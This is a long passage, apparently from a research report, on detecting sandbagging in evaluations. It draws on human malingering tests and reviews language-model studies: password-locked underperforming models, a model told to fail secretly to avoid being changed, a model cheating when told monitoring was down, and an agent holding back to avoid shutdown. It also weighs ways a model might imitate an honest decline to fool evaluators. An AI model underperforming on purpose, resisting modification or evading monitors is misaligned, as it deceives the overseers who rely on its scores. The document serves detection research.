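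Orthey and colleagues tried to detect people who deliberately mix right and wrong answers. They told students to feign red-green colour blindness and analysed the 73 who said they had used this strategy. Each student saw 100 pairs of red and green squares and had to pick the green one. The comparison group was 10,000 simulated guessers. In the standard version of the test, the total score barely separated the students from the guessers (AUC 0.53), but the number of switches between right and wrong answers worked better (AUC 0.69). People trying to look random switch too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. That gap is two standard deviations over 100 answers but less than one over 24, so short tests can't reliably detect it. An AI agent with a command line could also avoid this pattern by using a random number generator.

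In another version, the researchers varied how faint the squares were. Faintness makes no difference to someone who can't tell the colours apart, but it affected the answers of 10 of the 36 students in this group. Six were right more often when the colours were strong, and four were right less often. Only 5% of the simulated guessers showed such a pattern. The students didn't know how a colour-blind person would respond to faintness, and they faked different responses.

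Response times can also reveal feigning, though the sign is slowness rather than the speed seen in rapid guessing. In *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury*, people told to feign impairment on a simple reaction test responded unusually slowly, and more erratically than either healthy people or patients with brain injuries. Clinicians may interpret a failed validity test as low effort, but faking a poor performance can take considerable mental work, as *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder* points out.

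### Honest patients who fail, and why one check is not enough

The ordinary pass mark catches more people than the below-chance rule, but it also flags more honest ones. Roor and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which good validity tests caught 69% of invalid performances and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. They also combined 47 studies covering 6,484 patients, and *Cognition and metacognition in functional motor symptoms and functional seizures* gives the failure rate as 16%. If both sets of figures applied to the same patients, about 10% of patients would have performed invalidly (0.69 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 ≈ 0.16), and more than half of those who failed would have given valid results.

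The rate of honest failures also depends on the illness. Roor and colleagues excluded patients with dementia or intellectual disability because too many of them fall below the standard pass marks even when they try. In one study they included, 46 of 64 patients with schizophrenia-related disorders failed a widely used test, compared with 2 of 20 neurological patients. It is hard to believe that all 46 were faking. In the brain-injury studies, failures ranged from none of 22 patients to 40 of 104.

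The hardest scores to interpret are those below the pass mark but well above chance, which on the 50-drawing test means about 33 to 44. *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* treats a score significantly below chance as the essential sign of malingering, but argues that researchers still need to establish what scores in this range mean.

Like an attention check, a single validity test measures effort only at the moment it is given. In 2009 the neuropsychologist Kyle Boone argued that examiners should sample effort throughout an examination. A patient's effort can change over several hours, and some patients fake problems in only one area, such as memory. Examiners can check repeatedly without adding much time by looking for signs of poor effort in the ordinary tests.

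In *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample at Diagnostic Evaluation*, an estimated 10% to 30% of adults being assessed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder gave results that were not credible, and failures occurred throughout the two-hour set of tests. The paper also warns that more checks mean more false alarms. With five independent checks that each wrongly flag 10% of honest people, 41% of honest people would fail at least one. Requiring two failures would reduce this to 8%, but would miss someone who gave up just before the last check.

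### Small models that were told to fail

In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that language models could be prompted or trained to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while performing normally on other tests. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli tested whether the below-chance argument would expose such behavior in three small models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini). Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of physics, law, psychology and economics. In one condition, the instructions told the model that it was taking an evaluation and should deliberately underperform, as if it were much weaker.

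None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama on law. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to fail and gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions. Llama changed its behaviour, but it seemed to choose by position instead of avoiding the right answers. It gave option E 32% of the time and option F 26%. On physics questions whose right answer was E, telling Llama to fail raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points.

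Some of the models could avoid right answers. When Cacioli told them to choose the *least likely* answer, Qwen's accuracy fell to 2.4% in economics and Phi's to 3% in psychology and economics. Llama's accuracy still didn't drop below chance. The instruction to "deliberately underperform" doesn't specify how to fail, and avoiding the right answer is only one of many ways.

Each question's options were always in the same order, so Llama's preference for E and F might have come from the arrangement of the wrong answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same models and 2,000 questions, but shifted each question's options by a random number of places. Only Llama followed the instruction to underperform well enough for the main analysis. Its accuracy dropped from 38.0% to 21.7%.

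| Llama-3-8B, told to underperform | Original order | Rotated order |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at E | 51.2% | 49.9% |
| Answers at F | 17.2% | 17.5% |
| Answers at G | 12.1% | 12.8% |

The preference for E, F and G remained after the rotation changed the text at every position. Llama got 72.1% of questions right when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. This rules out the arrangement of the wrong answers as the main cause. It doesn't show whether Llama was biased toward the letter E or the fifth place in the list, because the letters stayed in order.

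The result was less clear for individual questions. Cacioli had decided in advance that Llama should choose the same letter before and after rotation on more than half of the questions, but it did so on only 37.3%. Given the preferences in the table, two unrelated sets of answers would agree on about 31% by chance. Llama therefore had a stable overall preference for a few positions, but the content of a question still influenced which one it chose.

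In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, Cacioli (2026) then tried six ways of telling Llama-3-8B and the newer Llama-3.1-8B to do badly on the same 2,000 questions. One instruction was to work out the most likely right answer and then choose a different one, which is the strategy assumed in the below-chance argument. Llama-3-8B gave option I 99.9% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B gave it 87.4% of the time, rather than avoiding the right answers. Both models had also chosen I every time when given the answer format but no question. With this instruction, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 9.9%, almost exactly chance.

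Other wordings had more mixed effects. With the ordinary instruction to underperform, the two models chose a single answer position 50% and 64% of the time, but they were still more likely to be right on questions they had got right when answering honestly than on the others. An evaluator who discarded all their answers would lose some information about their ability.

When these small models fail deliberately, their answers look much like those of a bored survey respondent who keeps ticking the same box. A sudden preference for one answer position late in an evaluation, say at item 60, would be good evidence that a model's behaviour had changed, but these experiments give no reason to conclude that it was trying to fail. Cacioli also doesn't know how often other kinds of pressure would produce the same pattern in a model that wasn't underperforming on purpose. All of the models had fewer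 than ten billion parameters and ran in compressed form, so more capable models may fail more selectively.

### A larger model with a reason to fail

Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, tested a much larger model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. They first looked for open models that would hide bad behaviour on their own when they suspected they were being watched. None of the 13 they tried did so reliably, so they gave Kimi a motive. In its instructions, they told it that its goal was to help as many users as possible and that its developers would change it if it scored high on a test of dangerous abilities. They also told it to secretly underperform on such tests.

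Kimi underperformed on 43% of a set of ordinary data-analysis problems when each came with a note saying it was part of a test of the ability to sabotage research, and on none of them without the note. In about half of the attempts with the note, Kimi expressed doubt in its reasoning about whether the test was what the note claimed, and in those attempts it nearly always answered properly.

To remove that doubt, the researchers trained Kimi on invented documents that treated the test as genuine. The rate of deliberate underperformance rose to 96%, and it stayed at zero without the note. Since the researchers had told Kimi to underperform, this doesn't show how likely an ordinary model is to do it, but it does show that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on whether it believes a high score will have consequences. A test may therefore find no underperformance because the model didn't believe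 that its score would have consequences.

### The auditing game

The most thorough test of detection methods is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published in December 2025 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. They set up a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team produced five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability. The blue team had to identify those models without knowing how many there were or how the red team had made them.

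The red team's underperforming models were *model organisms*, models that researchers train to show a known behaviour so that they can test detectors on it. Each did badly unless its input contained a password. With the password, it had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one evaluation, which proved it still had the ability. The honest models couldn't score more than five points below the models they were made from, but the red team could give them odd habits to attract suspicion. The red team also chose the evaluations, which covered reasoning, programming, science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe.

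The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours studying the models without training them, then up to 80 more with training allowed. The table shows the team's stated confidence that each model was underperforming on purpose.

| Model | What the red team had made | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama 3.3 70B, imitating the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
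| Oak | Llama 3.3 70B, underperforming only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of Llama 3.1 8B, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one of the five models without training and two with it. With so few models, this isn't strong evidence that its methods were worse than guessing, since coin tosses would get one or none right 19% of the time. The scoring rules also rewarded confidence above 90% for underperforming models, so the blue team may have exaggerated. Still, after 160 hours it concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two underperforming models.

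### What reading and prompting missed

The blue team read transcripts by hand and had other models look for suspicious mistakes. In a practice game, this had exposed one of the two underperforming models and produced no false accusations. That model had learned from examples of a model following instructions to do badly, and some of its errors were obviously intentional. The red team trained Cedar to copy the probabilities that a weaker model gave to each possible next word, so Cedar's mistakes looked like that model's honest mistakes. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar counted five trombones as one and gave too low a total, much as Llama 3.1 8B did.

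Some honest models were wrongly suspected of underperforming on purpose. An automated reviewer noticed that Baobab had scored 49.9% on the science questions and suggested that it had aimed for a score that was neither suspiciously high nor suspiciously low. Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, and the blue team had an unpadded copy of the same model as a trusted reference. The team expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size, so it found ordinary failures suspicious, including Yew's habit of repeating commands that had already failed. Anyone who looks for lost effort in an agent's log could make the same mistake if they overestimate what the agent can do.

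The blue team based its early judgments mainly on how the models responded to changes in the prompt, which mostly misled them. The team tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to underperform, because they thought a large improvement would reveal hidden ability. But honest models sometimes improved as much as dishonest ones, and different models responded to different prompts. Cedar improved less than Yew. The method succeeded only with Oak, whose eight-point rise on the hacking challenges correctly made the team suspicious.

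Questioning the models directly didn't work either. *Did you lie?* (2026) later asked models from the auditing game and several ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to sandbagging in response to 3 of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B in response to 6. The ordinary Gemma and gpt-oss models made no false admissions, so the error rate seems to depend heavily on the model.

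### Looking inside the models

The blue team also used *probes*, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's internal activity. The team trained them to distinguish a model told to pretend to be honest from the same model told to pretend to be dishonest. The probes correctly gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, which made them the best method available before training was allowed, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

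The blue team had some reason to be cautious about the probes. Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, as the red team had hoped, and the probes for Oak did not work properly. The blue team discovered this by telling Oak to underperform and checking whether its deception score rose. It didn't, so the team ignored Oak's probes. Without this check, they might have treated a meaningless score as evidence that Oak was honest.

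After the game, the researchers tried *noise injection*, a method introduced in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) that makes small random changes to a model's parameters. These changes normally make a model worse, but they can improve an underperforming model by disrupting whatever makes it hold back. In models that had only been told to underperform, the researchers had seen the best score with noise reach about twice the score without it.

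The gain was much smaller in the game's trained models. On tasks where they were underperforming, their best score with added noise averaged 1.09 times their normal score, compared with 1.04 times on tasks where they were performing well. For a model that normally scores 40%, those ratios give about 44% and about 42%. Some improvement is likely even without underperformance, because the method keeps the best result from many attempts. Repeating an evaluation at many noise levels would also take a lot of time and compute for an agent whose runs take hours.

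### What training recovered

Training was the most successful method. The blue team trained a model many times on one correct solution from a stronger model, then tested it on the rest of the evaluation. This restored Cedar's full performance, and the team changed its mind about Cedar. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges. When the researchers tried it later, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

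This also shows why a gain from training is a poor measure of how much a model was holding back. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain came from something else. Baobab, an honest model, also gained 10 points on the science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it, and the trusted Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 on some reasoning tasks. Several models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the example's moves. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score, which would favour lucky results.

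Training on an example from one task did not always raise scores on others. A solution to a science question raised Cedar's scores on hacking and tic-tac-toe, because Cedar was underperforming broadly, but examples from other tasks had almost no effect on Oak's hacking score. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had restored hidden abilities in some earlier studies, did not improve any of the models in the game and usually made them worse.

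The researchers conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do could train every model on an example and use the higher score, without deciding which ones had been dishonest. That would have helped with both Cedar and Oak. But the score alone wouldn't show whether the earlier result was low because of a deliberate choice, a bad habit or a misunderstood format.

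This might work less well on a model that had its own reasons to hold back. Such a model might perform well during training to avoid being changed, then underperform again when it thought training was over. For long, open-ended work, there may be no correct example to train on. An evaluator could reward good attempts instead, but a model that consistently did badly would produce few to reward. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that a detector that catches one fixed kind of sandbagging may miss an opponent that adapts to it.

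### Deliberate failure that begins partway

In almost all of these experiments, the tendency to fail stayed the same throughout the test. Cacioli's models answered every question in a fresh conversation, so no question came late in a session. Cedar and Oak responded to a password, and Kimi responded to a note attached to each question. Detecting these models doesn't show that a method can find the point at which an initially honest model starts to fail.

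No published experiment appears to have had a language model work properly for part of a session and then deliberately underperform. The agents that shared a notebook at Anthropic did cut back partway through their work, but that was not a planned experiment.

Orthey and colleagues describe an old case in which the psychologists Hiscock and Hiscock suspected a patient of malingering. He had to remember a five-digit number for a few seconds and then choose it from two options. The test had three blocks of 24 trials, with delays of 5, 10 and 15 seconds. A five-year-old scored above chance in every block. The patient scored at chance with the shortest delay and below chance with the two longer ones, apparently because he thought longer delays should make the task harder. His total score would have hidden this change. Dividing a test into blocks makes such a change visible but leaves less evidence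 in each block. With 24 trials, a score is significantly below chance at the usual 5% level only if 7 or fewer answers are right.

The only AI study in which effort clearly changes partway through a test uses a simulated decision-maker instead of a language model. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent taking a 50-step test of dangerous abilities. At each step it chooses one of five actions. The most dangerous earns 78.4 points on average and the safest 2.4. The agent's goal is to earn points, but if its total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down. If it stays below the threshold, it can act freely for a further period after the test.

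The researchers calculated the agent's best strategy from the points it expects during the rest of the test plus its chance of surviving times the points it expects afterwards. With a threshold of 1,000 and 100 free steps after the test, survival is worth about 7,840 points, far more than the agent could earn during the test. But always choosing the most dangerous action would take it to the threshold in about 13 steps. Its best strategy is therefore to choose that action for roughly the first 5 to 10 steps and then switch mostly to weaker ones. With a stricter threshold of 200, it has to hold back much sooner.

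Dyer and colleagues also tested whether an evaluator could recognise this strategy from the scores alone. Their likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the scores are if the agent is following the strategy with how probable they are if it is incapable and always takes the safest action. The test separated the two almost perfectly with a threshold of 500, but was nearly useless with a threshold of 100, even when the agent had only 100 free steps to gain. At the lower threshold, the agent held back almost from the start.

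The test needs a precise description of both kinds of agent, which nobody has for a real language model. It also doesn't cover an agent that starts well and gets worse for a reason other than sandbagging. Ten high scores followed by forty low ones are very unlikely from an agent that was incapable all along, so the test would probably classify a fatigue-like decline as sandbagging.

Haroen and colleagues' method could help fill this gap. A researcher could give Kimi 100 data-analysis questions in one session and introduce the note about dangerous abilities at a randomly chosen question. In other sessions, the researcher would use a neutral note of the same length, in case the interruption itself affected performance. The researcher would know at which question Kimi first had a reason to fail, and could check whether a changepoint search found that question or one nearby.

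## Tests that could tell the causes of a decline apart

When an evaluator finds a real drop in performance partway through a run, studying the record more closely may not show whether the system was sandbagging. A system that can imitate a weaker one can probably also imitate one whose ability declines over a long run.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the red team trained Cedar to copy a weaker model's mistakes, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Similar training might teach a model to imitate tiring. A developer could collect a model's honest work from late in long sessions, when it makes more mistakes, and train a copy to work like that from a chosen point onwards. Nobody appears to have tried this, so the idea that it might work is an inference from Cedar.

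Bayes' rule shows how a good imitation would affect the evidence:

odds of sandbagging after seeing the record = odds before × *P*(record if sandbagging) / *P*(record if honest decline)

If the imitation is perfect, the two probabilities are equal and the odds don't change, however long the record is. Real imitations may be imperfect, but they could improve. Dyer and colleagues point out that an agent that can work out the best way to hold back might also realise that their test can detect that method, and choose a subtler one.

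### Whether imitation leaves inconsistencies

A system that fakes a decline clumsily may leave traces. *Same Question, Different Lies* proposes a test that looks for inconsistency in how a system fails. A system that really can't answer a question should be confused in much the same way however the question is worded, but one that is pretending has to choose how to fail each time, and its choices may not match. The test asks each question in several wordings, turns the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and averages the distances between them. It gave a useful signal where other methods that rely only on a model's answers failed. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, report that a consistency test of this kind caught 67% of sandbagging with a 5% false positive rate.

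Lin and colleagues also found two errors in other detectors that matter for late declines. One lie detector caught 89% of cases when tested on a mixture of models but only 2% when the honest and dishonest answers came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise models instead of lies. Comparing the early and late parts of one run avoids that error. The second error is harder to avoid. A trusted model that reviewed the answers tended to rate wrong ones as suspicious. The late part of a declining run contains more wrong answers whatever the cause, so such a reviewer could flag every decline as sandbagging. Comparing the wrong answers from the late part with the wrong answers from the early part would be fairer.

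Honest mistakes can be inconsistent too. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence before each question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Answers that changed more were more likely to be wrong. The amount of change separated right answers from wrong ones well on arithmetic word problems (an AUROC of 0.92) but poorly on high-school statistics (0.60). A system that honestly loses track of its work would therefore probably become less consistent. Inconsistency late in an evaluation is evidence of sandbagging only if it exceeds what honest declines produce, and there seems to be no published baseline for that.

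Another kind of inconsistency is failing easy questions while passing hard ones. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of questions in eight safety benchmarks from the answers of up to 192 models. They then told models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution, which made them look safer than usual rather than less able. The researchers set an index of unlikely answer patterns to flag 10% of ordinary models. It caught 90% of runs in which the extra caution applied to one category of harm and 97% of those in which a phrase triggered it, but only 35% of runs in which it applied to everything. Comparing a model with its own earlier results caught 84% of the runs in which the caution applied to everything. An evaluator who has found a late drop has already made this comparison, since the first part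 of the run shows what the system can do, but the comparison only confirms the drop and doesn't explain it.

Some models also can't reliably fail on purpose. *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) used prompts designed to make older models underperform. On MMLU, a broad exam, GPT-4o-mini reasoned about failing but still correctly answered 78% of the questions it could normally answer. On simple arithmetic, where choosing any other option was enough to fail, the two models analysed gave the right answer despite such reasoning only 4% to 8% of the time.

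Training can remove these difficulties. Cedar's answers are presumably about as consistent as those of the model it learned to copy, and Cacioli warns that a sophisticated enough model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of an honest one. Consistent answers therefore don't rule out imitation, although inconsistent ones can expose a clumsy attempt.

Changing the conditions of the run is more promising. If a system is still trying but declines because the session is long, it should do well again in a new session. A system faking this kind of decline must also do well in the new session to be convincing, which shows the evaluator what it can do. If performance doesn't recover, the long session is a less likely explanation.

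### What each cause predicts

The table shows how each of six changes is expected to affect the late part of a run. An asterisk marks a prediction supported by at least some evidence from AI systems. The other predictions are based on reasoning alone.

| Change | Harder late items | Exhausted allowance | Lost or crowded context | Learned early stopping | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the items | Drop disappears* | Drop stays | Drop stays | Drop stays | Drop stays, unless particular items trigger it |
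| Restart at the drop with a fresh context | No recovery | Recovery if the allowance also restarts | Recovery* | Recovery, perhaps followed by another drop | Recovery only if the reason to fail was in the old context |
| Keep the context and ask the system to continue | No recovery | No recovery | Little recovery | Some recovery* | Little recovery |
| Enlarge the allowance | No recovery | Recovery* | Little recovery | Little recovery, or a later drop | No recovery |
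| Change what the score is said to be for | No change | No change | No change | Usually no change | Recovery if the system believes it* |
| Train briefly on correct examples | Sometimes a gain* | Little gain | Gain mainly if the examples come from long sessions* | Probably a gain | Large gain* |

Three of the asterisks are based on results described earlier: *AMEL* for shuffling, McFadyen and colleagues for a larger allowance, and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* for asking the system to continue. Because asking can itself help, an evaluator should also ask before the drop in some runs, to measure how much it helps when nothing has gone wrong.

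### Restarting with a fresh context

The best evidence on fresh contexts comes from *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), which compared agents doing each task in its own session with agents doing the same tasks in a row. The long sessions had up to 20 personal-assistant tasks or 40 programming tasks, and agents kept their conversation and any files they had made. DeepSeek v4 Pro's success rate was 5.9 percentage points lower on average in the long sessions, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed close to their fresh-session results. A smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, solved 45.8% of the programming tasks in fresh sessions and 25.6% in long ones, and got worse as the long sessions went on. The models had no obvious reason to hold back, so ordinary declines can disappear in a fresh context. Albayaydh and colleagues cite an even larger effect in web agents, whose success fell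 from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came inside a longer history.

How much an agent writes is a poor measure of whether it has recovered. The three larger models wrote 20% to 60% fewer tokens in long sessions, including the two whose accuracy held up. On the assistant tasks, the drop began with the second task, well before the context was full. Part of it was efficiency, since agents could reuse scripts and already knew the code. After each summary of the old context, DeepSeek's output rose for two tasks, from 29% to 46% of its fresh-session level, but its success rate didn't recover.

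An evaluator who restarts the agent also has to decide what to erase. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it in later tasks. In long sessions, runs that used scripts with fixed limits succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. If a restart clears the conversation but keeps the files, a faulty script could keep accuracy low, but deleting the files also removes useful work.

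This is a bigger problem for a single long task, where later steps need earlier results. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that repeatedly replacing an agent's context made it less successful, even though it could look the information up again. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested mostly small or older models on synthetic tasks and found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks got longer. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. But shortening the history also removed some of the models' own working, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two.

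When the steps depend on each other, a restart that doesn't raise accuracy is hard to interpret. Restarting some runs well before the drop would show how much the restart itself lowers accuracy. If a restart at step 60 lowers accuracy by ten points, a restart at step 120 that leaves accuracy unchanged may have removed a cause of the decline.

Enlarging the allowance and enlarging the context window are separate tests, and the effect of a larger window is hard to predict. When Froger and colleagues raised the window from 200,000 to a million tokens on the programming tasks, all three of the larger models did worse in long sessions. DeepSeek finished 15.1 points below its fresh-session result. In *EdgeBench* (2026), the same increase raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 throughout 12-hour runs, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 at the end. Opus 4.8 was a newer model, and a history of work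 on one problem may be more useful than a history of unrelated tasks, which could explain the different results.

The kind of session also matters for training. Froger and colleagues trained Muse Glimmer-30B by reinforcement learning on 9,600 assistant tasks. When each task came in a fresh session, the drop in the model's performance from working in long programming sessions stayed about the same (20.2 points before training and 21.9 after). When the tasks followed a long history, the drop shrank to 6.0 points. The training was far from brief, but the result suggests that a correct example from a fresh session would do little to reverse a decline caused by a long context. If one short example did restore late accuracy, a hidden ability or a bad habit would become a more likely explanation. As the auditing game showed, though, the gain alone wouldn't prove sandbagging.

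### Changing what the score is for

A changed-stakes test repeats the run with a different statement about how people will use the score. Evaluators might tell the system in one run that a high score will lead to restrictions on it, and in the other that the score will have no effect on it. The two statements should have the same length and position, because any added text might change behaviour.

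The wording of the statement can make a large difference. In *Systematic Sandbagging Evaluations on Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, accuracy was 18% to 24% with the statements that lowered it most, which described restrictions on the model's autonomy or limits on its abilities. It was 96% to 97% with the statements that lowered it least, which described improvements to the model's abilities. Chaudhary compared two statements in three other models of that period and found almost no effect. One warned that developers would remove the skill if the model scored above 50%, and the other warned that they would remove it if the score was low. In 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy was never more than 4.4 points lower with the first statement. These models are old, but the results differ enough to be a good reason to try several statements.

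A system may also not believe the statement, as Kimi K2.6 often didn't when a note described its test as dangerous. Haroen and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment on cheating. They told DeepSeek V3.1 to maximise its test score but to hide that goal whenever it might be observed, then added a notice that the monitoring system was down. It cheated in 16% of attempts, and in 58% after they trained it on invented documents that made the notice more credible. It never cheated in responses where it doubted the notice. A changed-stakes test that shows no difference therefore doesn't rule out sandbagging.

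*Playing Dumb* avoids an explicit statement by writing each question in two forms, one that looks like an exam and one that looks like an ordinary user's request. In models instructed to sandbag, accuracy differed by more than 50% between the two forms. To test a late decline this way, the evaluator would need to ask the casual questions in a separate session, because they would hardly look casual after 120 exam questions. That would change both the context and the apparent stakes, so the evaluator would also need to ask the exam versions in a fresh session to separate the two effects.

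Recovery doesn't prove sandbagging either, because a model that has learned to produce what graders reward might also respond to the alternative statement. That statement should therefore not mention thoroughness, honesty or checking.

### An invented example

Suppose a system answers 200 separate questions in one session. In repeated runs, each with the questions in a new random order, its accuracy is 70% up to item 120 and 35% afterwards. Harder late items can't explain the drop because the order is random, and the logs show that the system had plenty of its allowance left. The remaining possible causes are trouble with the long context, learned early stopping (in this case, a habit of rushing to the end) and sandbagging.

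The evaluator sets up two arms:

- **Fresh context.** The system answers the last 80 questions in a new session. The instructions still give the original purpose of the score, and add that 84 of the first 120 answers were right. A system that is holding back to keep its total down would still have a reason to do so. The comparison runs get the same line about the total at item 121 but keep their context.
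- **Changed stakes.** The system takes the whole test in one session, but the opening instructions say that the score will have no consequences for it.

To interpret the results, the evaluator needs to estimate how often performance would recover under each cause. The figures below are guesses made for this example.

| Cause | Starting probability | Recovers with fresh context | Recovers with changed stakes |
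|---|---|---|---|
| Context trouble | 60% | 90% | 5% |
| Learned early stopping | 30% | 80% | 15% |
| Sandbagging | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Suppose accuracy stays at 35% with a fresh context but returns to 70% when the stakes change. For sandbagging, the evaluator multiplies the starting probability by the chance of each result: 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.042. The same calculation gives 0.003 for context trouble and 0.009 for early stopping. The three values add up to 0.054, so the probability of sandbagging rises from 10% to 0.042 / 0.054, or 78%. This calculation assumes that the two results are independent for any given cause.

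| Fresh context | Changed stakes | Context trouble | Early stopping | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers | No change | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| No change | Recovers | 6% | 17% | 78% |
| Recovers | Recovers | 33% | 44% | 22% |
| No change | No change | 42% | 38% | 21% |

The first two results are fairly informative about sandbagging, but the last two leave all three causes plausible. Even the first result does little to distinguish context trouble from early stopping, because a fresh session should help with both. Asking the system to continue in the old context would distinguish them better.

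The evaluator could also change the stated threshold to test whether the system is tracking its score. The original run ended with 112 right answers, or 56%, which would fit an attempt to stay below 60%. If the stated limit were 50%, the system would have to switch from 70% to 35% accuracy by about item 85 to finish with fewer than 100 right answers. If context trouble caused the decline, the drop should stay near item 120. The prediction of an earlier drop comes from Dyer and colleagues' simulated agent, which held back sooner under stricter thresholds, and nobody seems to have tested it on a language model.

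### How many runs the tests need

An arm may well show a partial recovery, such as from 35% to 50%. If every answer were independent, a test with a 5% false positive rate would need about 170 answers per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Each run has 80 late answers, so three runs per arm would seem to be enough.

However, answers within a run aren't independent, because a run that goes badly tends to go badly on many items. If the underlying late accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, the correlation between answers in the same run is about 0.05. At that correlation, 80 answers are worth about 16 independent ones (80 / (1 + 79 × 0.05)), and the evaluator needs about 12 runs per arm. With three, the difference between the arms would have a standard error of about 10 points, and a 15-point improvement could easily be luck.

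An average of 50% can also result from two different patterns. Every run might recover partly, or three in seven might recover completely while the others stay at 35%. The second pattern would suggest that something varies between runs, such as whether the system believed the new statement. Plotting each run separately would show which pattern occurred.

### False alarms when sandbagging is rare

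Suppose 2% of runs involve sandbagging, and a test catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. In 1,000 runs, it flags 16 of the 20 sandbagging runs and 49 of the 980 others. So only 16 of the 65 flagged runs, or about 25%, involve sandbagging. With the 67% detection rate that Lin and colleagues report for the consistency test, the figure would be 21%.

If a second test with the same accuracy also flagged the run, and its errors were independent of the first test's, the figure would rise from 25% to 84%. The independence assumption is optimistic, since sensitivity to wording could make an honest model fail both a consistency test and a changed-stakes test.

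The evaluator also has to start from the probability of sandbagging among runs with a late drop, not the 2% that applies to all runs. If half of the 20 sandbagging systems began partway through, and 100 of the 980 honest runs also had a late drop, sandbagging would account for 10 of 110 drops, or 9%. That is close to the 10% starting probability in the invented example. If that example had started from 2%, the pair of results pointing most strongly to sandbagging would have raised the probability to only 39%, instead of 78%.

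Nobody knows the true rate of sandbagging. In *White Box Control at UK AISI*, Bloom and Taylor report no overt signs of it in the UK AI Security Institute's then-recent testing runs. That is mildly reassuring, but a search for overt signs would probably miss a system like Cedar. Even with a perfect detector, finding no cases in 300 runs would be compatible with a rate of up to about 1%.

### Declines with several causes

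One cause can produce another, as when agents that have lost information repeat work until their allowance runs out. Yang and colleagues describe a severe case in which a settings error during a training campaign made 98.3% of attempts to summarise the full history fail, leaving agents with only a short fragment of it. The agents' average number of turns rose from 22 to 30 and more runs hit the time limit, but penalising long runs would not have restored the missing history.

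Testing one change at a time can therefore mislead, and it is better to test combinations. In the invented example, suppose late accuracy is 35% normally, 50% with a fresh context, 45% with changed stakes and 70% with both. The changes add 15 and 10 points separately but 35 together. No single share of the drop can be blamed on the stakes, because changing them adds 10 points in the old context and 20 in a fresh one. The evaluator can say that the context and the stakes both contribute, and that changing one increases the gain from changing the other.

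Showing that the extra 10 points aren't luck would take many more runs, about 190 across the four conditions if runs vary as much as before. An evaluator who can't do that many should report that both changes helped and leave open whether the effect of one depends on the other.

A system could also use an unintended weakness to disguise sandbagging. If its accuracy normally falls to 55% late in a session, deliberately lowering it to 35% would look like a severe case of an ordinary problem. A fresh context might then remove the unintended part of the decline and leave the deliberate part, which is another reason to take a partial recovery seriously.

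### Which score to report

A report on the invented system should give both its full score, 56%, and its score before the drop, 70%. As with System A, the full score is the right one for a customer who needs everything done in one session, and the earlier score is the better estimate of ability, give or take about eight points. Froger and colleagues similarly report results from fresh and long sessions side by side.

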